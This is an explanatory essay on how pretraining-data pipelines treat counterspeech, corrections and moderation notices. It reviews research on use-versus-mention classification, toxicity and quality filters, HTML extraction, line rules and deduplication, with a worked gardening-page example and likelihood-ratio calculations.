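Counterspeech is speech that opposes hateful or false claims, and it often has to repeat them. A classifier that can tell use from mention should be able to keep counterspeech. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this with 1,826 pairs, each a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. One statement called the Covid-19 vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeated the phrase to say it was inaccurate. The longest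 run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

In the first of two tasks, a model had to decide whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 made this mistake less often (7 and 8 per cent), but it classified half of the genuine misinformation as mention.

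The second task, deciding whether a text was hateful or false, was closer to filtering. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10 per cent of the replies to misinformation as false. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and missed 37 per cent of the hate speech itself. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the replies it had failed to recognise as mention in the first task, compared with 5 per cent of those it had recognised.

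GPT-4 flagged 29 per cent of the replies to hate speech that had quotation marks and 7 per cent of those that didn't, although quotation marks are the usual sign that a writer is mentioning words and not using them. For misinformation, the figures were 25 and 10 per cent. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote the more severe language word for word to distance themselves from it. Judging from the percentages, only about seven of the replies to hate speech had quotation marks, so the first comparison is weak. The second is somewhat stronger because it is based on about 20 such replies.

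GPT-4's error rate also varied with the target of the hatred. It wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the replies that defended Jews, but only about 1 per cent of those that defended women or migrants. A filter with this fault would remove a much larger share of the evidence for some norms against abuse than for others.

Better instructions reduced the errors. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful words doesn't make a text hateful, showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 per cent for misinformation. It also caught slightly less of the real hate speech (77.6 per cent, down from 80) and misinformation (89.6 per cent, down from 92). For hate speech, the examples alone produced slightly more than half of the improvement,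 and the definition and instruction alone produced slightly less than half.

GPT-4 was the newest model in the study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models, which might well do better. A recent test with a similar aim, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), covers older and simpler kinds of program. Its main comparison has 144 sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English, half of which use a slur against women while the other half condemn its use. A placeholder replaced the slur, so the programs had to rely on other words, such as the Hindi for "don't say" and "wrong". The best program flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 insults. Even simple programs can therefore learn to recognise a rebuke when the slur is hidden. An ordinary filter processes the slur as well, and may give it far more weight than the words around it.

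Computing time also limits what corpus builders can do. Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts with the language model Llama 3.1, but only five minutes with a small classifier trained on Llama's labels. A prompt that works well with GPT-4 is of little direct use for filtering a whole web corpus unless someone can train a much faster classifier to make the same distinction.

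A classifier that wrongly removes one rebuke in five is still less destructive than a word list, which removes every page that quotes a slur, however large the corpus. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance that it would remove all of five rebukes of the same slur would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The errors are probably not independent, since all five contain the same word, but some rebukes would usually survive in a large corpus.

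### What filtering does to a model

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion adjustable values, on differently filtered versions of C4 and another large corpus, the Pile. Their version of C4 had not gone through the word list. They filtered for toxicity with Perspective and for quality with a classifier that compares pages with approved sources such as Wikipedia and books. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the least toxic or the highest-quality text. The table shows how some of these filters changed average question-answering performance, compared with a model trained on all of C4.

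| Filter | Share of C4 left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity, inverse | 92% | +1.7% |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Quality, inverse | 73% | −3.1% |

Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising it. The inverse toxicity filter gave the best recognition results on every dataset. Quality filters improved recognition by about 2 per cent but also made the models more likely to produce toxic text.

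Data loss can't fully explain the harm the toxicity filter did, because the strictest quality filter removed even more data and performance still rose slightly. The effects on recognition were probably modest, though. Books made up about 7 per cent of the Pile and were among its most profane text. When Longpre and colleagues removed them all, recognition fell by 1.3 per cent and toxic output by 6.2 per cent.

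All the models received further training on labelled examples before the recognition tests, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed. Recognising an insult requires knowing something about the norm it breaks. But a toxicity filter removes both insults and the replies that condemn them, and the experiment doesn't show which loss made the models worse at recognising insults. The cause may just be that they had seen fewer insults.

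In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping more toxic text in training data. They trained small Olmo models, with about a billion parameters, on different mixtures of clean and toxic data. Models trained on more toxic data initially produced more toxic text, but their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with those of other features. This made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text. With that adjustment, they balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained on clean data.

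These results are consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that exposure helps recognition. Both studies used models that are tiny by today's standards, and neither varied the amount of counterspeech separately.

### How much text the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They looked only at sentences that named a person they could identify, and measured the share of these mentions each filter would remove. Three toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, and a list of slurs each removed less than 1 per cent. C4's word list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent, depending on the gender and origin of the people named.

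Quality filters removed far more text, between 11 and 45 per cent, but not because it was harmful. A filter that used Wikipedia as its model of good writing kept 85 per cent of all sentences and at least 90 per cent of those that a toxicity filter had flagged. Another, which used pages popular on Reddit, kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common after filtering than before.

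Most offensive text, and probably most text that quotes it, would thus survive a mild classifier or a quality filter. This is good evidence against the idea that modern filters strip every quarrel from the web. But the figures count sentences, whereas C4's builders dropped whole pages. If 2 per cent of sentences contained a listed word and these were scattered at random, the share of 20-sentence pages with at least one would be:

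1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The true share is lower because such words tend to occur together, but it is still likely to be well above 2 per cent.

Results also vary widely with the same classifier. Longpre and colleagues removed 24 per cent of C4 with a threshold of 0.5, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6 per cent of C4 scored that high. Only the version Welbl and colleagues measured had been filtered with the word list, which can explain part of this difference but hardly all of it. Different classifiers also disagree. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, one classifier flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that another had flagged. Whether a particular rebuke stays in a corpus may depend largely on which program the corpus builder chose.

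A low overall removal rate does not prove that few rebukes are lost, because rebukes are rare. If one sentence in 5,000 quoted an insult to condemn it, a filter could remove every such sentence and raise its removal rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

Outsiders can rarely check what happened to a particular model's training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about their filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mentioned no filter for harmful text.

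### What annotators would have kept

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked people which of the sentences flagged by automatic filters they would have removed. They ran four pretraining filters, including C4's list, and three guardrails (models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers) on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and could explain what harm might come from keeping or removing each one.

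The two students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that a guardrail flagged. These percentages don't apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students' judgement also can't represent everyone's, and they agreed with each other on 85 per cent of the sentences.

The researchers sorted the students' explanations into categories and counted the sentences in each. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). For example, one flagged sentence described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The next most common reasons were political viewpoints (54), the representation of a group (37), the visibility of sex workers (22) and first-person testimony (16).

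Counterspeech, corrections and rules are not among the reasons. They may have been rare in the sample, but the method would also have made them hard to notice. The students read single sentences, and a sentence taken out of a thread often doesn't show that it was a reply. A rebuke for swearing at a moderator would also not have entered the sample unless it mentioned gender or origin.

No study seems to have measured how much sanction text is lost to toxicity filters. It wouldn't be difficult to collect rebukes, such as the removal notices on r/changemyview, and ordinary comments from the same threads, run several filters on both, and compare how much of each they remove.

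### Filters meant to keep counterspeech

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from a filter designed partly to avoid the problem. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." For each page, a language model calculated how likely each statement was to follow the page's opening. If the likelihood was high, the page probably expressed similar views, so the filter dropped it. The researchers hoped that, with a shorter word list, this method would catch hateful pages that use no forbidden words and keep pages that quote such words to explain or oppose them.

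It succeeded only in part. Eleven people from the researchers' company read samples of what the filter would drop and what it would keep. Text that explained or opposed harmful views made up 5.86 per cent of the first group and 0.80 per cent of the second. Let f be the share of the corpus that the filter drops, and let a and b be the shares of such text in the dropped and kept groups. The filter then loses this proportion of all the text that explains or opposes harmful views:

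fa / [fa + (1 − f)b]

The final version dropped 3.7 per cent of the corpus, which gives a loss of about 22 per cent. If the samples instead represent the 10 per cent of pages with the highest scores, which Ngo and colleagues also mention, the loss is about 45 per cent. By the same calculation, a harmful page was only about one and a half times as likely to be dropped as a page that explained or opposed harmful views. These losses are in addition to whatever the word list had already removed. Pages that explain or oppose harmful views are a broader category than sanctions, since they would include an encyclopedia article on the history of racism.

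The filter against hateful text dropped one page that contained the "HOUSE RULES" for comments on a newspaper's website, which asked readers to be civil and to avoid libellous or hateful material. The page exceeded the threshold only narrowly. The model probably rated the statement about Antifa as a likely continuation because people often post similar remarks on such pages. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a filter can remove a statement of a rule even when the statement contains no offensive words.

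Another approach is to label toxic text instead of dropping it. For their collection of old books and newspapers, Arnett and colleagues rated texts from 0 to 3 on five subjects, including racial bias and violence. A text that mentions a stereotype objectively gets 0, so the scale distinguishes mentioning a stereotype from using it. Texts with low totals stay as they are. For those in the middle range, Llama 3.1 writes a content warning that explains why the content may be harmful. It rewrites the worst texts to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the original style as it can.

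A content warning preserves the offence and adds a criticism of it, so the training data contains something much like a sanction. But Llama wrote that criticism in 2024, and the text's first readers may have seen nothing wrong with the original. Rewriting is riskier for anyone using the corpus as evidence, because it attributes a polite sentence to an author who never wrote it. Unless the corpus marks the change, a reader could mistake Llama's wording for evidence of nineteenth-century manners.

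## Page extraction, quality filters and deduplication

Offensive language accounts for only a small part of what corpus builders discard. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) removed nearly 90 per cent of the documents they took from Common Crawl, although they screened for adult content only by web address. About half of the documents were removed because they weren't in English. Most of the others removed were repetitive, badly formatted or duplicates.

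A hypothetical page on a gardening website illustrates how such steps affect evidence about norms. Its 600-word article about pruning apple trees has twelve paragraphs, and one sentence reads "Wait until the tree has lost it's leaves." A reader has commented, "'It's leaves' should be 'its leaves', without the apostrophe." The line "Comment removed by moderator under rule 3" has replaced somebody else's rude reply. A link at the foot of the page, labelled "Site rules", leads to the text of rule 3. The page thus contains a mistake, a correction, the trace of a sanction and a pointer to a rule statement.

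### Fetching the page

The crawler may fetch the article but not the rules, in which case the corpus would contain a notice about rule 3 but not the rule itself. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

Some builders also block whole websites. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, reddit.com, stackoverflow.com, stackexchange.com and github.com because its builders expected others to add these sites from separate collections. A model trained only on RefinedWeb would therefore miss Wikipedia's Manual of Style, the removal notices on r/changemyview and the public code reviews on GitHub, however well written. The gardening site isn't on the list, so its page goes on to the next step.

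### Finding the main text

Common Crawl supplies each page as its original HTML, the code that a browser displays, and as plain text, which includes menus and footers. C4 starts from the plain text, as does *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes). In both cases, all the visible text of the gardening page would reach the next step, including the words "Site rules".

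Most newer corpora start from the HTML and use an extractor, a program that tries to keep the main text and drop everything else. The popular extractors don't necessarily drop comments. Trafilatura's *Core functions* shows that it includes them unless the user switches them off. An NVIDIA data-curation tool runs Trafilatura with every option but one at its default, so it keeps comments too.

*RefinedWeb* used Trafilatura to extract text from web pages. So did *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author and describes a 15-trillion-token corpus. Both papers describe the extraction step but neither gives the comment setting, so knowing the extractor doesn't settle whether a correction posted as a comment survived. *DataComp-LM* used Resiliparse instead. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists an option to treat comments as main content, but doesn't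 explain what happens if the user doesn't set it.

The link is much less likely to remain in the extracted text. In Resiliparse's worked example, extracting only the main content removes the navigation menu and the footer. Trafilatura omits link destinations by default, and RefinedWeb's builders also deleted any web addresses left in the text. RefinedWeb therefore wouldn't contain the address of the rules even if the moderator had pasted it into the notice.

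Trafilatura also drops formatting by default. If the reader had put the two forms in italics instead of quotation marks, the plain text would read "It's leaves should be its leaves", with nothing to show that the words were being mentioned rather than used.

Tests of extractors measure how closely their output matches the text that people have marked as the main content, with 1 being a perfect match. In *AICC* (2025), Trafilatura scored 0.64 on all pages but 0.58 on conversational ones, such as forums and question-and-answer pages. Resiliparse fell from 0.62 to 0.53. AICC's own extractor, which uses a language model, scored 0.77 on conversational pages. Its overall lead may be smaller, because in *WCXB* (2026), a separate benchmark, it scored 0.83 on all pages, compared with about 0.79 for Trafilatura and 0.80 for Resiliparse. The conversation is the main text on a forum but usually not below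 an article, so article comments may well fare worse than these scores suggest.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages end up in the corpus. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors on the same crawl and put the results through the same filters. Models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard tests, but only 39 per cent of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. In *FLUX* (2026), 10,000 crawl files yielded 54.6 billion English tokens with Resiliparse and 35.5 billion with Trafilatura. Much of the extra text is probably menus and the like, since WCXB found that Resiliparse recovered only slightly more of the required passages than Trafilatura (74.5 per cent, against 69.5).

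### Line and length rules

If the correction and the notice both survive extraction, they next go through filters that check the form of each line or of the whole page. The table gives the measured loss of text of all kinds, and then what each rule would do to the invented lines. No corpus builder seems to have measured how many corrections or moderation notices these rules remove.

| Corpus | What the rules drop | Measured loss | Correction (inferred) | Notice (inferred) |
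|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lines without final punctuation or with fewer than three words | About 30% of tokens, for the punctuation rule | Stays | Goes |
| RefinedWeb | One-word lines, counters such as "3 likes", lines mainly in capitals | About 50% of documents, for all its quality rules | Stays | Stays |
| Dolma | Paragraphs without final punctuation | 23% of characters | Stays | Goes |
| FineWeb | Pages with too many short, repeated or unpunctuated lines | About 22% of tokens | Stays | Stays |

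The figure for C4 comes from the FineWeb paper, which tested the punctuation rule on the crawl C4 was made from and rejected it because it removed too much. C4 and Dolma keep the reader's correction only because it ends with a full stop. If the reader had used the common shorthand "*its", C4's rule and RefinedWeb's would both have removed the correction.

FineWeb's rules keep or drop whole pages, so other people's comments can affect whether a correction is kept. The filter drops a page if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The gardening page has fourteen longer lines, twelve of which are paragraphs. If thirty readers added remarks such as "Great tip!" and the extractor kept them, short lines would make up 30 of 44, or 68 per cent, and the filter would drop the page, including the correction.

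Two other C4 filters, which FineWeb also adopted, can remove text that states rules. One drops lines that mention terms of use or cookies. It removes less than 0.5 per cent of tokens, but some of those lines tell people how to behave on the site. The other drops any page that contains a curly bracket. It removes only 2.8 per cent of tokens, but it would drop a guide that shows Java programmers where to put an opening brace. Anyone who starts from FineWeb, as *GneissWeb* (2025) does, can't recover such pages from it.

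More recent pipelines may use a language model to judge individual lines. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a filter for advertisements, navigation bars and "templated boilerplate" that rule-based cleaning had missed. A moderation notice is a template, so this filter would probably remove it. A reader's correction is more likely to remain, since its wording varies from reader to reader.

### Quality classifiers and votes

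A quality classifier scores whole pages, so a correction in a comment is kept or removed along with the article. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, the language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with an emphasis on material suited to schoolchildren. A faster classifier was trained on most of these ratings and scored the rest of FineWeb. The builders kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. An article about pruning could score above or below that threshold, and a comment about an apostrophe would hardly change the page's score.

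RefinedWeb's builders avoided such classifiers for fear of introducing biases, and Dolma's builders judged quality with simple rules instead.

Some corpora also use votes as a proxy for quality. WebText, the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, included only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Dolma applies a similar minimum to Reddit comments, excluding those with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes). It also excludes comments shorter than 500 characters and anything that moderators removed or users deleted.

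If the exchange about the apostrophe had taken place on Reddit, Dolma's filters would almost certainly have removed it. The correction has 61 characters, and the minimum is 500. It might also have too few votes, because corrections are replies and some start quarrels, and Soldaini and colleagues note that low scores are more common deep in a thread and on comments likely to provoke emotional exchanges. A moderator's explanation could reach 500 characters if it came from a long template, but then Dolma's search for identical comments would probably reduce hundreds of copies to one.

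Dolma also stores each surviving comment as a separate document, because models trained on separate comments scored better than models trained on threads kept together. A long reply that begins "You can't say that here" would therefore survive without the words it condemned. The invented correction is less vulnerable because it quotes both forms.

### Repeated text

Deduplication removes text that occurs more than once. In *CCNet* (2019), repeated paragraphs made up 70 per cent of the text in a crawl. CCNet's program, which Dolma's builders also used, ignores differences in capitals, numbers and punctuation when it compares paragraphs. It removes menus and cookie warnings, but it would also treat "Comment removed by moderator under rule 3" and the same notice under rule 5 as copies. If the gardener corrected the apostrophe and the crawler had both versions of the paragraph, the program would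 treat them as copies too, because "it's" and "its" are identical without punctuation.

Many builders also look for pages that are nearly the same, using a method called MinHash. It divides each page into overlapping sequences of five words, computes a set of short codes from them and sorts the codes into r groups of b codes each. Two pages count as duplicates if all the codes in any one group match. If s is the similarity of the pages (the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either), the probability of a match is:

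P = 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

FineWeb uses 14 groups of 8 hashes. If another website has copied the gardening article without the comments, 596 of the original's 612 sequences also occur in the copy, so the similarity s is 0.97 and a match is practically certain. FineWeb then keeps one of the two pages at random, so the correction has an even chance of surviving. If the comments were as long as the article, s would be about 0.5 and the chance of a match only 5 per cent. A long argument about grammar is therefore much less likely to be removed at this step than a single correction.

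Whether a correction survives also depends on when the page was crawled. Dolma keeps one copy of each web address from 25 crawls, and this step alone removed 53 per cent of its documents. If that copy predates the reader's comment, the correction is lost. FineWeb's builders compare pages only within each crawl, so both the earlier and the later version can survive. They first tried comparing pages across all 96 crawls, which removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest crawls. What remained of a 2013 crawl was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

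After using MinHash, RefinedWeb's builders also searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that still occurred word for word in more than one place, and they removed every copy. If two newspaper columnists quoted the same long passage from a style guide, the passage could disappear from both columns and from the guide, which might leave a columnist's complaint about the rule without the rule itself. The program described in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) can keep one copy instead. Its builders found 156,000 occurrences in Common Crawl of a menu listing the months, which shows why they wanted such a tool.

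Removing copies of a style guide keeps a reader from counting the same evidence more than once, but deduplication can't distinguish copying from independent agreement. If five hundred moderators independently enforce similar rules and announce it through the same forum software, deduplication also reduces their notices to one or none.

Recent corpus builders still remove many exact duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) covers twelve years of crawls and keeps one copy of each identical document, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, or 22 per cent of the total. Many of the removed documents were repeated visits to unchanged pages, so the share of distinct writing lost is much lower than 78 per cent.

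### What survives well

Published style guides and usage columns should pass most of these filters because they consist of full sentences in long paragraphs and teach something. A comparison of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu supports this indirectly. The FineWeb-Edu classifier strongly favoured pages about education and teaching over those about entertainment or travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting text from Wikipedia and academic papers, while those trained on FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit and 4chan. This kind of quality filtering therefore shifts a corpus from conversation towards reference works.

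Page extraction can damage or remove the most useful part of a style guide, which is often a table listing wrong and right forms side by side. Li and colleagues found that the extractor jusText generally removes tables, Trafilatura can lose the contents of cells, and Resiliparse sometimes runs columns together. Models trained partly on pages with tables answered 11.9 per cent of test questions about tables correctly when Resiliparse had extracted the pages, compared with 3.7 per cent for Trafilatura and 1.6 per cent for jusText. If a table loses the headings "Wrong" and "Right", the text no longer shows which form the guide recommends.

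Question-and-answer pages probably fall in between. An answer that explains "its" and "it's" in three paragraphs would pass the line rules and might score well with a classifier. But extractors handle such pages less reliably than ordinary articles, and RefinedWeb blocks Stack Exchange.

Filtered corpora tend to keep rule statements, which can overstate norms, and to lose corrections, apologies and removal notices. A reader of such a corpus could still learn that "its leaves" is the recommended form, but would have less evidence that ordinary people object to "it's leaves".

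### How survival changes the likelihood ratio

Several moderate losses can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that extraction keeps 60 per cent of corrections, line rules keep 70 per cent of those, and classifiers and deduplication keep 25 per cent of what is left. About one correction in ten would survive. The Dolma paper reports that its filters for quality, harmful content and repetition removed mostly different text, so together they removed much more than any one of them did.

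Let k be the share of comments about norms that survive, and m the share of mistaken comments that treat an artefact as a standard. If each regularity attracts at most one comment, the likelihood ratios become:

LR(E present) = k × P(E | norm) / (m × P(E | artefact))

LR(E absent) = (1 − k × P(E | norm)) / (1 − m × P(E | artefact))

The table uses the same invented figures as before, in which a comment exists for 30 per cent of norms and 2 per cent of artefacts. The survival rates are also invented.

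| Comments on norms that survive | Comments on artefacts that survive | Ratio if one is found | Ratio if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 15 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 10% | 15 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.7 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 10% | 135 | 0.73 |

When filters remove nine in ten comments regardless of topic, a surviving comment is as informative as it would be without filtering, because its chance of surviving is the same whether or not the norm exists. But finding no comments is then almost no evidence against a norm. It lowers the probability of a norm from 50 to 49 per cent, compared with 42 per cent without filtering.

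Unequal survival weakens the evidence more. In the third row, finding a comment raises the probability from 50 to only about 63 per cent, instead of 94. This could happen if most evidence of real norms consisted of short corrections below articles, while mistaken claims came from long, confident columns explaining why the web uses single spaces. The fourth row shows the reverse case, where real norms appear in published guides and mistakes appear in stray remarks in comment sections. Both cases are plausible, and which is more accurate probably depends on the kind of norm. Guides state spelling rules, but the only evidence for a gardening forum's unwritten rule is its members' remarks.

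Norms that people discuss a lot are much harder to lose. If a norm attracted 20 independent comments and each had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

For such a norm, finding nothing would again be informative. If 2 per cent of artefacts had one mistaken comment each, with the same chance of survival, the likelihood ratio for finding none would be about 0.12, which would lower the probability of a norm from 50 to 11 per cent.

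This calculation holds only if the comments are on different pages and in different words. If all 20 complaints about the apostrophe had been posted under one article, a classifier that rejected the article would have removed them all.
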